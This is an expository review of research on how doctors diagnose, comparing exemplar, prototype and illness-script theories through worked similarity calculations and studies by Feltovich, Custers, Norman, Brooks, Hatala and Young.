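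Suppose the doctor has read a triage note saying "heart failure" and gives that finding a weight of 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. The heart failure patients move closer to the man, because the pain they lacked now matters less. Their distance is 0.2 and their combined similarity is 3 × 0.449 = 1.348. The embolism patients move away, to distances of 0.8 and 0.6, and contribute only 0.041 + 0.091 = 0.132. The share for embolism drops to 0.132 / 1.480, or about 0.09. This is a framing effect, since only the doctor's attention has changed, not the man or the doctor's memories.

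The same weights can produce anchoring. If the doctor later compares the man's calves and finds the left one larger, the man's features become (1, 1, 1). The share for embolism then roughly doubles under both sets of weights, from 0.30 to 0.62 under equal weights but only from 0.09 to 0.18 under the weights that followed the note. The doctor has taken the calf into account but will probably still diagnose heart failure.

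The last variation returns to equal weights and uncompared calves, and adds one remembered patient. Last week the doctor treated someone with known heart failure, pain on breathing and no visible difference between the calves, and the cause turned out to be an embolism. That patient matches the man on all three findings, so the similarity is 1. The share for embolism rises to 1.333 / (1.333 + 0.791), or about 0.63. If last week's patient had turned out to have only heart failure, the share would have fallen to about 0.16. One remembered patient can therefore shift the diagnosis in either direction, much as in availability bias.

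The similarity calculation does not depend on how long ago the doctor saw a patient. To explain why recent patients matter more, a theorist has to add something, such as a memory strength that fades with time. Script theory needed a similar addition to explain availability.

### Where the weights come from

The weight of 0.6 is illustrative, but there is evidence that attention changes similarity in roughly this way. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky recorded how often people confused 16 simple stimuli with one another and used the confusions to place the stimuli on a map. Distances on the map accurately predicted how people sorted the same stimuli in four tasks, if the attention weights could change from task to task.

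Nobody has a comparable map of emergency patients. If researchers can choose the attention weights after seeing the diagnosis, the model can fit almost any diagnosis. To get a prediction about the triage note that could turn out wrong, they need separate evidence of what the doctor paid attention to, such as the questions the doctor asks.

Similarity may also determine whether a patient feels familiar. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* examines whether people recognise an item by its summed similarity to everything in memory, regardless of category. In the example, that sum is 1.12 under equal weights and 1.48 under the weights that followed the note. If familiarity works this way, reading "heart failure" makes the man seem more familiar while making the correct diagnosis less likely. A doctor who relies on a feeling of strangeness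 to know when to slow down would then get less warning when a misdiagnosis was more likely.

### Can an average do the same work?

Two findings had seemed to show that people store prototypes. After studying examples of a category, people classify its average member about as well as the examples, even though they have never seen it. They also forget how to classify the examples faster than they forget how to classify the average member.

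A memory containing only examples can produce both results. Nosofsky and Johansen point out that the average member resembles many stored examples, whereas a studied example may closely resemble only itself. Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting as a blurring of memories, which in Nosofsky's formula means a lower c. A studied example then loses the advantage of exactly matching its stored copy. In their illustration, blurring lowered the predicted accuracy on a new item from 91 to 69 percent, and lowered it further for a studied item.

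Medin and Schaffer therefore built categories for which the two theories made different predictions. They kept an item's distance from the average constant and varied how many stored examples closely resembled it. Prototype theory predicts that this would make no difference. In four experiments, with geometric shapes and drawings of faces, the exemplar model fitted people's answers better. In the last experiment, its predictions of how often people would classify each item correctly were off by less than five percentage points on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.72, compared with 0.41 for a prototype-style model.

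Medin and Schaffer acknowledge that the differences in numerical accuracy were mostly small. Each category also had only a handful of examples, which were easily confused with those of the rival category. These conditions favour memorising individual items. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people with heart failure might find an average more useful.

### Predictions that separate the theories

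The exemplar account, unlike the prototype and script accounts, predicts that a similar earlier case will help the doctor diagnose the breathless man much more than a dissimilar case of the same disease. Suppose last week's embolism patient had been a woman with no heart disease, no pain and one swollen calf. She differs from the man on all three findings, so her similarity to him is exp(−4), or 0.02. Remembering her raises the share for embolism only from 0.30 to 0.31, while remembering the identical patient raises it to 0.63. If doctors use a ready-made script, the two patients should help about equally, since both give the doctor practice with the script for pulmonary embolism.

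A similar case could also help a doctor who relies on prototypes, because an average of two patients shifts noticeably when a third is added. The contrast between exemplars and prototypes is clearer when the doctor remembers many patients. For example, a doctor might remember 60 heart failure patients and 40 embolism patients, in the same proportions as before, with a sensitivity of 12 to represent detailed memory. Adding one embolism patient identical to the man raises the exemplar share from 0.25 to 0.56. If the doctor compares him only with the average patient for each disease, the share rises from 0.12 to 0.14.

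With a sensitivity of 4, however, the same added patient raises the exemplar share only from 0.30 to 0.33, because many moderately similar patients outweigh one perfect match. Exemplar theory therefore implies that a single remembered patient will sway an experienced doctor only if that patient is much more similar to the new case than the others are.

Even a large effect of seeing a similar case would not rule out scripts. A doctor who learns from last week's patient that people with heart failure can also have clots has learned something general, which could become part of a script. A better test uses an earlier patient who resembles the new one in ways unrelated to either disease, such as having once worked as a bus driver. A script for pulmonary embolism would not include that detail, and it would cancel out in an average of many patients. If it still influenced the diagnosis, that would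 suggest the doctor was remembering the earlier patient.

Young (2009), in *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features In A Medical Diagnosis*, explains that exemplar theory differs here because it says doctors store whole patients, including irrelevant details. Suppose the breathless man is a retired bus driver, and his job counts as a fourth finding with the same weight as the others. The share for embolism is 0.31 if none of the five remembered patients drove a bus, but 0.51 if the embolism patient with matching calves did. A doctor who gave jobs no weight would be unaffected, so exemplar theory allows such errors but doesn't require them.

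Remembering apparently useless details has advantages. Medin and Schaffer observe that tameness does not help a child tell dogs from cats, but will later help the child tell dogs from wolves. Young adds that storing patients individually preserves information about how much they vary. A doctor who remembers an embolism patient with normal legs can compare the next such patient with that one, whereas an average of past patients would mainly reflect the usual swollen calf.

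If doctors diagnose by comparing new patients with ones they remember, as exemplar theory holds, equally trained doctors should make different mistakes because they remember different patients. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (Norman and Brooks, 1997) reports that expert dermatologists predicted only 11 to 60 percent of their colleagues' errors. This fits exemplar theory but is weak evidence for it, because errors caused by haste or inattention would be just as hard for a colleague to predict.

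### How memories carry the frequency of disease

A doctor's remembered patients also provide a rough record of how common diseases are. Medin and Schaffer suggest treating an item that people have seen twice as two stored items. The three heart failure patients in the example therefore count for more together than the two embolism patients, before the doctor considers how similar any of them is to the man.

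Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of the doctor choosing embolism over heart failure equal the ratio of the numbers of stored patients multiplied by the ratio of their average similarities. With equal weights, the odds are 2/3 × 0.167/0.264, or 0.42, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30. The calculation has the same form as Bayes's theorem, with the numbers of patients in place of the odds before the evidence, but the doctor doesn't need to know any statistics. A prototype carries no information about the number of patients, since an average of three patients looks the same as an average of 300. A script carries this information only if use makes the script easier to activate.

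The accuracy of this record depends on the doctor's experience. Two embolisms among five remembered patients is far too many for a man like this, since only 1.1 percent of the veterans' visits led to that diagnosis, but a doctor who had worked in a clot clinic might well remember such a group. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, warn that specialised practice and chance both distort what doctors see. They cite a study in which residents who believed a disease was more common were more likely to suggest it as a diagnosis. Doctors may also never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. If they sent a man with a clot home with a diagnosis of heart failure, and never heard that another hospital had found the clot, they would remember him as a heart failure patient and be more likely to make the same mistake again.

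Some cases are also easier to recall than others. Medin and Schaffer compare their theory with the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who described availability in 1973. Most of the people Tversky and Kahneman questioned wrongly thought that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, probably because words are easier to retrieve by their first letter. A doctor could similarly give more weight to one dramatic embolism than to several unremarkable ones because it is easier to recall.

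### Pure and mixed accounts

A doctor might remember individual patients and also have scripts or prototypes. Some such mixture seems unavoidable in medicine, because in a pure exemplar model a disease with no stored patients has a total similarity of zero and the doctor can never diagnose it. Yet students recognise diseases they have only read about. Norman similarly notes that experienced doctors may have seen a rare disease long ago or never. A defender of the pure model could count textbook descriptions as stored cases, but then "exemplar" would no longer mean the memory of a patient. Young adds that if remembered cases were enough, medical schools could train doctors by showing them many cases and teaching them little else.

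General knowledge and remembered cases may also work together on a single finding. Young gives the example of "crushing chest pain", which a patient might describe as feeling squished in a vise. A doctor can learn the general term from a textbook, but recognises the patient's description sooner after hearing the comparison before. Hannah and Brooks studied this with imaginary animals. Among people who classified by listing typical features, suggesting a wrong category rather than the right one raised the rate of wrong answers by 13 percentage points when the misleading feature looked exactly as it had in training, but by only 5 points when it was tilted slightly. Among people who used a counting rule, such as two features out of three, the increase was about 4 points for either version. Memory of a feature's exact appearance therefore affected people who were examining features one at a time,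 which is a problem for any theory that equates non-analytic reasoning with matching whole cases.

For familiar diseases, pure and mixed accounts are much harder to tell apart. In *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, Hintzman (1986) simulated a memory that stores only individual experiences, each as a separate trace. A cue activates all the traces at once, each in proportion to its similarity to the cue, and the memory returns their combined content. It can therefore produce general knowledge without storing any. A doctor with this kind of memory could describe the typical heart failure patient, so the description would not show that the doctor has a stored prototype or script.

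If one earlier patient influences a diagnosis, that is evidence against the view that doctors use only general knowledge. But it also cannot show whether doctors rely only on remembered patients or use scripts as well, since the effect could occur in either case. Finding no effect would not settle the question either. A doctor who uses both may have used a script on that occasion, and a doctor who relies only on remembered patients may not have found the earlier one similar enough.

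Norman, Young and Brooks (2007) conclude that people at every level, from novice to subspecialist, diagnose partly by similarity to a particular earlier case. This fits poorly with Schmidt and Boshuizen's theory, in which such memories come last in the development of expertise. Norman and his colleagues also think that people probably cannot observe the process in themselves, so asking doctors whether they used an illness script or a remembered patient is unlikely to help. A doctor who says a man was "a textbook case of heart failure" may have diagnosed him by his similarity to a patient from last winter without knowing it.

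## Interviews, recall tests and reading times

Much of the evidence for illness scripts comes from comparing what people at different stages of training know, what they mention while working on a case, and how quickly they take in the case. Researchers can make these comparisons even if doctors cannot say how they recognised a disease.

### Diseases that come to mind together

The 1984 study by Feltovich and colleagues compared twelve people at the University of Minnesota who had very different amounts of experience with heart defects in children. Each diagnosed the same four cases from hospital records. They read the findings aloud one at a time, in a fixed order, and said what they were thinking.

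In two of the cases, the early findings were misleading. One child had a narrowing just below the aortic valve, through which the heart pumps blood to the body. The early findings suggested a narrowing at the valve itself, which is more common. But a narrow valve normally clicks as it opens, and this child's heart did not click. The missing click was a discriminating feature, a finding that separates two diseases that otherwise look alike. In the other child, the veins from the lungs led to the wrong side of the heart. The heart sounded as if it had a hole between the upper chambers, a much more common defect, but such a hole would not explain the child's slightly blue skin.

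The table gives the number of people in each group who reached the correct diagnosis. The fellows were specialists near the end of their training.

| Group | Heart patients each had managed | Narrowing below the valve | Misplaced lung veins | Fetal vessel still open | Blocked valve to the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four students | 25 to 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Four trainees | About 150 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
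| Two fellows | About 400 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two faculty members | 5,000 to 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Everyone recognised the open fetal vessel, a common defect that the findings clearly indicated. On the other three cases, the students gave one correct answer out of 12 and the faculty members five out of six. The fellows got two out of six, slightly worse than the trainees' five out of 12, but with only two fellows the difference could easily be due to chance.

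The groups also differed in which diseases they considered. Feltovich and colleagues had listed in advance the diseases doctors might confuse with the correct one. In the first case, these were narrowings at, below and above the valve. One student, two trainees and three of the four fellows and faculty members mentioned all three. When the students reached the heart sounds in the second case, all four mentioned only the hole.

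One of the two faculty members named several related diseases as soon as a strong clue appeared, while the other pursued the most likely disease and turned to related ones when a finding counted against it. Feltovich and colleagues concluded that experts store easily confused diseases as a group, so that thinking of one helps them think of the others. A doctor with this kind of memory might think of a clot in the breathless man because it resembles heart failure, even without knowing about his operation. A doctor whose scripts were all separate would need some finding to bring the clot to mind.

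Participants did not always consider a disease they knew about. Six of the twelve never considered a narrowing below the valve, yet all six could describe the condition when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. One participant telephoned the next day to say that the answer to the second case had "dawned on him in the shower".

Other errors came from faulty knowledge. Four people recognised that the missing click counted against a narrow valve, but diagnosed one anyway. Two of them seem to have believed that a narrow valve enlarges the aorta, the artery beyond it, and that the enlarged aorta then causes the click. When the x-ray showed a large aorta, they stopped worrying about the click. In reality the narrow valve causes both effects separately, so the missing click still counts against the diagnosis even when the aorta is large. Their introductory textbook stated or strongly implied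 the mistaken account. Given what they believed, keeping the diagnosis was reasonable, even though it looks like anchoring bias.

Some people had the right disease in mind but misjudged how much it can vary. One trainee considered the misplaced veins but rejected that diagnosis because she thought a five-year-old was too old to have the condition. The age range in her illness script was too narrow. In the fourth case, three trainees followed a textbook rule about the electrical direction of the heartbeat and diagnosed a blockage in the wrong valve. The experts also knew the rule but wanted a more extreme reading before applying it.

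### How much the patient's background helps

Pie Hobus, a researcher at Maastricht, and several colleagues studied how doctors use a patient's background when they know almost nothing else. In *Contextual factors in the activation of first diagnostic hypotheses* (Hobus, Schmidt and colleagues, 1987), 18 experienced doctors and 17 novices saw 32 short cases, each with three slides showing a portrait of the patient, a chart of earlier illnesses, and the complaint. The experienced doctors produced almost 50 percent more correct hypotheses. They also remembered more of the background afterwards, especially the parts relevant to the patient's problem. Better memory went with more accurate diagnosis only among the experienced doctors.

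That experiment did not show how much of the advantage came from the background, because experienced doctors might also have done better with the complaint alone. In a study published in 1988, Hobus and others compared diagnoses made with and without the background. According to Custers and colleagues, the background raised accuracy by about 75 percent for experienced family doctors and about 37 percent for new graduates. If these are relative gains, and both groups had diagnosed 40 percent of cases correctly from the complaint alone, the background would have brought the experienced doctors to 70 percent and the new graduates to about 55 percent. Custers and colleagues add that a 1990 study essentially confirmed the result.

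Script theory predicts this result if enabling conditions are added to the script late. But a gain of 37 percent is substantial, so the new graduates were clearly using the background to some extent. Custers and colleagues (1998) therefore go too far when they describe less experienced participants in this research as unable to benefit from it.

The 1988 and 1990 studies also used patients whose background was typical of their disease, so relying on the background nearly always helped. The breathless man's record is different, because "heart failure" is true but misleading. A doctor who has learned to get more from a patient's background may be more likely to miss his clot. Comparing experienced and inexperienced doctors on patients whose background suggests the wrong disease would test this.

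### Reading a case word by word

In their 1996 experiment, Custers and colleagues varied how typical the patient's background was. They recruited 30 final-year students with about two years on the wards and 30 family doctors who had practised for almost 12 years on average. Before each case, the experimenter named a disease and asked the participant to decide whether the patient had it. The participant then read the case on a screen, one statement at a time, pressing a button to move on. At the end, they answered yes or no and estimated the probability of the disease.

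The researchers wrote 16 cases in four versions each, and each participant saw one version of every case. In the fully typical version of the kidney stone case, a 47-year-old shopkeeper who has had stones before is rolling across the room in pain. The pain comes in waves and spreads to his groin, and he has seen blood in his urine. In the second version, a 32-year-old woman with no history of stones has the same symptoms. In the third, the shopkeeper has stabbing pains, a slight fever and a frequent urge to urinate, which stones could cause but probably didn't. In the fourth, the woman has these less typical symptoms.

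Custers and colleagues also included a few contradictory cases, in which the patient had a completely different disease from the one the experimenter named. The table shows the average reading time per word, in milliseconds, and the average probability estimate.

| Type of case | Students: reading time | Doctors: reading time | Students: estimate | Doctors: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical background and symptoms | 230 | 190 | 73% | 80% |
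| Atypical background, typical symptoms | 240 | 221 | 62% | 60% |
| Typical background, atypical symptoms | 253 | 224 | 53% | 57% |
| Atypical background and symptoms | 268 | 232 | 41% | 41% |
| Contradictory | 246 | 218 | 12% | 8% |

As predicted, the doctors read faster than the students, who took about 14 percent longer per word, and both groups read typical cases faster than atypical ones. Both groups also became less confident as the cases became less typical. The doctors' average confidence fell from 80 percent for fully typical cases to 41 percent for fully atypical ones.

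The more specific prediction was that an atypical background would slow the doctors but have little effect on the students. Custers and colleagues first tested this on the statements about background, and found that each group took about as long to read atypical backgrounds as typical ones.

They then looked at how the background affected how quickly people read the symptoms that followed. Typical symptoms were especially quick to read after a typical background, which fits the idea that a script comes to mind as a whole. The effect seemed to come entirely from the doctors, but the difference between doctors and students narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

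The probability estimates gave clearer support. Across the two kinds of symptoms, an atypical background lowered the doctors' estimates by an average of 18 percentage points and the students' by 12, a statistically significant difference. Atypical symptoms lowered both groups' estimates by 21 points. The students therefore gave symptoms as much weight as the doctors did but gave background less, though they did not ignore it.

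The doctors' larger change of 18 points wasn't necessarily more accurate than the students' 12, because nobody knew how many patients like the 32-year-old woman really have kidney stones. The typical cases may also have favoured the doctors slightly, because Custers and colleagues based them on descriptions from experienced participants in an earlier study.

The contradictory cases confirmed another prediction, that unusual but possible patients would be the hardest to judge. Participants slowed down at first in these cases, taking 278 milliseconds per word to read the background, but had sped up to 203 by the time they reached the symptoms. They then answered yes or no in 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for fully typical cases and 6.1 for fully atypical ones.

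Exemplar theory could explain much of this too. A fully typical patient closely resembles many earlier patients, and in the exemplar formula the first mismatch reduces similarity more than the second. The doctors' reading times fit this pattern. Making either the background or the symptoms atypical added 31 to 34 milliseconds per word, and making the other atypical as well added only 8 to 11 more. Their probability estimates don't fit it, because each change lowered them by a roughly similar 17 to 22 points.

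The experimenter also named the disease before every case, so the participants only had to judge whether a script fitted. The breathless man's doctor isn't told the disease and first has to think of the right script. Custers and colleagues accept that their results allow no definite conclusions about the role of scripts in actual diagnosis.

### Naming the background when asked

Interviews suggest that the students gave less weight to background even though they knew which backgrounds go with which diseases. In a 1989 study by Hobus and others, described by Custers and colleagues, doctors were asked to describe a typical patient with a given disease. New doctors mentioned 2.61 enabling conditions on average, and experienced family doctors mentioned 3.07. This difference is much smaller than the difference in how well such groups used the background to diagnose.

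In 1998, Custers and colleagues extended the study to 90 people at four levels and 17 diseases. They asked half the participants to describe a typical patient with each disease and the other half to describe its "clinical picture", a phrase that doesn't point to the patient's background. The table shows the average number of enabling conditions they mentioned per disease, and the number of statements about the fault for both halves together.

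| Group | Enabling conditions: typical patient | Enabling conditions: clinical picture | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-year students | 0.91 | 0.68 | 1.81 |
| Sixth-year students | 2.17 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Trainee family doctors | 2.97 | 1.13 | 0.70 |
| Family doctors | 2.47 | 1.57 | 0.57 |

The falling number of fault statements fits the theory of encapsulation. The sixth-year students named nearly as many enabling conditions as the family doctors when describing a typical patient, but far fewer when describing the clinical picture. Custers and colleagues attributed this difference to unfinished scripts.

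Another explanation is that students and doctors understood the question differently. A student who has learned that "clinical picture" means signs and symptoms would leave out the patient's age even if they strongly associated it with the disease. Family doctors also mentioned fewer enabling conditions when asked for the clinical picture, so the wording affected their answers too.

If experience with patients builds scripts, people who have seen more patients should mention more enabling conditions. Custers and colleagues therefore asked everyone except the fourth-year students how many patients they had seen with each disease. Among the sixth-year students, the total number of patients seen correlated at 0.63 with the number of enabling conditions mentioned. The correlation was only 0.10 among the trainee family doctors and 0.01 among the family doctors.

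Perhaps the first few patients teach most of what there is to learn about background. But the scale for counting patients stopped at "more than 20" per disease, which hid many of the differences among experienced doctors. The correlation among the students could also arise if keen students both see more patients and read more about each disease.

Comparing diseases rather than people gave a more consistent result. At each of the three levels, participants tended to mention more enabling conditions for the diseases they had seen more often, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.50. With 17 diseases, only one of the correlations was statistically significant. Common diseases may also get more attention in textbooks and lectures, so the extra knowledge may not come from seeing patients.

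### When trainees remember more than experts

Experts usually remember material from their own field better than beginners do. In medicine, however, when participants read a case and then write down what they remember, those in the middle of their training often recall more than either beginners or experts. Schmidt, Boshuizen and Hobus (1988) called this the "intermediate effect" in *Transitory Stages in the Development of Medical Expertise*. Schmidt and Boshuizen later noted that researchers had found the effect with different cases and groups of people. It also occurs when people explain the biology behind a case, since those in the middle of their training tend to give the longest explanations.

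The usual explanation is that trainees have to work harder to understand the case. A trainee reading about the breathless man might connect his weak heart with his swollen legs and his low oxygen, and each connection makes the details easier to recall. An expert might store much of the same information as "worsening heart failure" and forget the exact oxygen level.

According to Custers and colleagues, when reading time was limited, the middle group lost its advantage and recall rose more steadily with experience, presumably because trainees no longer had time to work through the details. This is evidence against another possible explanation for experts' lower recall, that they don't bother to write down details they consider trivial. If that were the reason, limiting the time should have made little difference, because experts would still have left those details out.

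Hobus and colleagues found that experienced doctors recalled more background than novices did. This result is compatible with the intermediate effect, which concerns people between novices and experts, because the study compared only two groups. Its three-slide cases also contained little biology for readers to work through.

How much someone remembers is therefore a poor measure of diagnostic skill, since a trainee can recall more than an expert and still miss the diagnosis. Recognising the right details is no better a measure. In a 1995 experiment by Custers, participants reconstructed a case by picking out its statements from a set that also included irrelevant ones. New doctors, experienced family doctors and students who had not begun clinical training did about equally well.

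### Everything a student can type in five minutes

Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) reported a much larger study of what students know about a disease in *‘Tell me what you know’*. They invited all 3,457 students at seven Brazilian medical schools to type everything they knew about heart attacks, and then about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease usually caused by smoking. Students had five minutes for each. The researchers received 447 usable answers about heart attacks and 429 about COPD.

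The researchers divided each student's answer into ideas. "Chest pain radiating to the jaw" counted as four: the pain, its location in the chest, the fact that it spreads, and where it spreads to. They also recorded how many of eight topics the student covered, such as causes, symptoms and treatment.

| Median per answer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
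| Correct ideas, heart attack | 8 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Correct ideas, COPD | 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Topics covered, heart attack | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topics covered, COPD | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Most of the improvement came by the third year, when these students begin seeing patients regularly. They also start courses organised around organs and cases that year, so the study can't separate the effect of the courses from that of seeing patients. The later levelling off may be due to the five-minute limit. From the third year on, the typical student used nearly all of that time, so more advanced students may have known much more than they had time to type.

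Valente and colleagues also measured organisation, meaning how closely students grouped ideas on the same topic. A score of 0 means no more grouping than chance, and 1 means perfect grouping. A student who covers only two topics can group them easily, so the researchers multiplied this score by log₁₀(C), where C is the number of topics. The adjusted score roughly doubled between the first and sixth years, from 0.28 to 0.60 for heart attacks and from 0.31 to 0.60 for COPD.

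For COPD, the increase reflects broader coverage more than better grouping. The median unadjusted score was 0.82 in the first year and 0.80 in the sixth, but the adjusted score also depends on how many topics a student covers. A student with an unadjusted score of 0.8 would get an adjusted score of 0.24 for covering two topics and 0.56 for covering five. For heart attacks, the median unadjusted score rose from 0.59 to 1.00, so grouping itself improved. Neither score depends on the order of the topics, so these results are not evidence that students store a disease as a sequence from background to fault to consequences.

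The researchers had expected students to use more encapsulated concepts as they advanced. They counted terms such as "atherosclerosis", which stands for the whole process of fatty deposits building up in an artery. Most answers contained one such term or none, and the two researchers who coded a sample of the answers often disagreed about these terms. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.57 for COPD and only 0.23 for heart attacks, which was not reliably better than chance. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether encapsulation increases with training.

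Asking students for everything they know may have made encapsulation hard to find, because it gives them a reason to explain "atherosclerosis" rather than just name it. Valente and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced doctors unpack such concepts when asked to explain them. Their study also included no practising doctors, who should use encapsulated concepts the most.

Only 12 to 13 percent of the invited students took part, and they did so immediately after a four-hour exam. Those willing to keep typing may have been unusually diligent or confident. If the qualities linked to volunteering differed between years, some of the differences in the years' results would come from who volunteered.

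### Marks for agreeing with experts

The script concordance test is another way to study scripts. People read vignettes, short written cases that leave some uncertainty, and judge how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis they are already considering. For the breathless man, an item might read, "You are thinking of worsening heart failure. You find that the left calf is larger than the right." The student then chooses whether heart failure is now much less likely, slightly less likely, just as likely, slightly more likely or much more likely.

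There is no single correct answer. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and the usual scoring gives full credit for the panel's most popular answer and partial credit for any other answer a panel member chose. Suppose six of ten panel members choose "slightly less likely", three choose "unchanged" and one chooses "much less likely". Students who choose these answers get 1, 3/6 = 0.5 and 1/6 ≈ 0.17 points respectively, and the other two answers earn nothing.

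The argument for this scoring is that good doctors disagree about uncertain cases. But some of the disagreement may be error. The three who chose "unchanged" may have had a good reason, for instance that the man could have both heart failure and a clot, or they may have overlooked the significance of the calf. The student gets half a point either way. If most of the panel made the same mistake, a student who avoided it would lose marks.

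The scoring can also reward caution. In this example, a student who answers "unchanged" to everything gets half a point without thinking about calves. When panel members seldom choose the two extreme answers, a student can gain marks by avoiding them. Two students with the same knowledge could then get different scores because one expresses opinions more strongly.

Valente and colleagues accept that the test can distinguish levels of training, but point out that it measures agreement with experts rather than how a student's scripts are organised. A student could choose the panel's answer because of a script, a remembered patient or a rule about swollen legs.

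### What comparing groups leaves open

Nearly all of these studies compared different people at different stages. Final-year students and family doctors differ not only in experience but also in age, medical school teaching, and career choice. The students in Custers's experiments would go on to many specialties, while the doctors had all chosen family medicine. Some of the difference in how they weighed patients' background could therefore have existed before the doctors saw their first patient. Following the same students into practice would reduce this problem, but it would not separate the effect of seeing patients from the effect of everything else they learned.

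Thinking aloud has a different weakness: people don't mention everything they think of. One of the two faculty members in Minnesota often named only a single disease, much as the students did. Feltovich and colleagues suspected that this expert had the related diseases in mind without mentioning them, but they took the students' silence as a sign that the diseases were not well connected in memory. The expert did name a group of diseases aloud in the fourth case, which gives their suspicion some support. Still, the recordings alone can't show whether someone who didn't mention the alternatives was considering them or hadn't thought of them.

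These methods also cannot show whether a doctor used a general script or remembered a particular patient, because doctors gain both from years of practice. A researcher has to control which patients the doctor remembers to separate the two.

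## Experiments with planted similar cases

Researchers can't choose which patients a doctor has treated, but they can add cases to the doctor's experience. In a typical experiment, people first see a set of cases picked by the researchers and later diagnose new ones, only some of which resemble an earlier case. Exemplar theory predicts that an earlier case will help mainly with new cases that resemble it, rather than with every case of the same disease. Norman and Brooks's group at McMaster ran most of these experiments.

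### Two rashes from one disease

*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) describes three experiments in which residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders. Some new cases looked like a case of the same disease that the doctors had seen earlier in the experiment, while others were of the same disease as an earlier case but looked different. The earlier cases helped more when the new case looked similar.

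This difference would not be explained by priming, a simpler explanation for any benefit from an earlier case. Priming means that meeting a word or idea makes it easier to think of again soon afterwards. A doctor who has just seen psoriasis may be readier to think of it, but that would help equally with every later case of psoriasis, whatever it looked like. Doctors might also have done worse on the dissimilar cases because they didn't think of the disease's name. Brooks and colleagues ruled this out by having the doctors choose from a list that always contained the correct diagnosis.

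Similarity also helped when doctors saw the new case two weeks after the earlier one. It made about as much difference for doctors who had to argue for several alternatives before choosing a diagnosis as for those who gave a quick first impression, so deliberation apparently did not remove the earlier case's influence.

Later summaries of the group's work on skin disorders describe a large effect, but not very precisely. Norman and Brooks write that similarity to a particular earlier case "accounts for about 30% of diagnosis". Norman, citing a 1994 experiment by Regehr and others, reports a gain in accuracy of about 40 percent for residents. If that gain is relative, residents who would otherwise have diagnosed 50 percent of cases correctly would have diagnosed 70 percent correctly.

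Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, report error rates for a related task. General practitioners rated how typical photographs of skin disorders were, and at least four weeks later they diagnosed a mixture of those photographs and new ones. They misdiagnosed 46 percent of the new typical photographs and 31 percent of the old ones. For atypical photographs, the error rates were 60 percent for new ones and 48 percent for old ones. The old photographs were identical to those seen earlier, not just similar, so the reduction of 12 to 15 percentage points is the benefit of an exact match after a month.

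The 1991 experiments do not rule out illness scripts, because a doctor who sees an unusual form of a disease may add it to the script. A stricter test needs a resemblance between cases that is unrelated to any disease, such as the breathless man's former job as a bus driver.

### The second banker

Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) used a detail of this kind in *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*. They taught 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Each tracing came with a short description of the patient.

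In an example from Norman's review, half the residents saw a heart attack tracing from a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw one from an 80-year-old woman. In the test, everyone saw a tracing from a 55-year-old banker with a left bundle branch block, a fault in conducting the electrical signal to the left side of the heart. The researchers had chosen tracings with two probable diagnoses, so a resident who remembered the first banker could plausibly misdiagnose the second with a heart attack.

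Hatala and colleagues report that residents diagnosed 46 percent of the test tracings correctly when they had not seen a similar patient, and 23 percent when they had. The students did equally well under both conditions.

Norman takes the residents' errors as a sign that they were unaware of the influence, since a doctor who noticed it could have dismissed the patient's job as irrelevant. That is plausible, but the two bankers were also the same age. Some residents may have thought they were one man returning to hospital, which would have made his earlier heart attack relevant.

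Young raises a different objection, that a middle-aged man in a stressful job fits the popular image of a heart attack patient, so the stereotype might have caused the error without memory playing a part. But all the residents saw the same banker in the test, and only their earlier cases differed, so the stereotype alone can't explain why one group did worse. It may still have made the first banker easier to remember.

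### Allen and Albert

Young, who worked with Norman and Brooks, designed an experiment to avoid both problems. The published version is Young, Brooks and Norman (2011), *The influence of familiar non-diagnostic information on the diagnostic decisions of novices*, and Young's thesis describes the method in detail. Thirty-six first-year psychology students learned simplified versions of four psychiatric disorders, each with four symptoms and no symptoms in common. They had to match at least 15 of the 16 symptoms to the right disorder before going on.

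They then practised on 12 patients, three with each disorder, and learned the correct diagnosis after each one. One of these patients might be Allen, a 65-year-old accountant close to retirement who looks after his wife, who has Alzheimer's disease. In the test they might meet Albert, a 64-year-old retired financial consultant who looks after his sister, who has Parkinson's disease. Young avoided stereotypes, for instance by using women for disorders that people associate with men.

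If Allen had schizophrenia, Albert would have two symptoms of schizophrenia and two of another disorder, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, so the rules supported both diagnoses equally. Participants divided 100 percent among the four disorders. On average, they gave 52.6 percent to the familiar patient's disorder and 38.9 percent to the alternative. An even split between the two would have given each about 46 percent, so the familiar patient raised the estimate for that disorder by about seven points.

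Participants also listed the relevant symptoms after the case had disappeared from the screen. On average, they named 1.87 of the two symptoms that supported the familiar patient's disorder and 1.72 of the two that supported the alternative.

A third of the participants took the test immediately, a third after a day and a third after a week. The published paper describes the effect as consistent across these delays, but the analysis in the thesis found that it grew with longer delays. With only 12 people in each group, the growth could be due to chance, but the effect showed no sign of fading within a week. Forgetting the rules does not explain the effect, because people tested after a day or a week could still recall about 88 percent of the symptoms.

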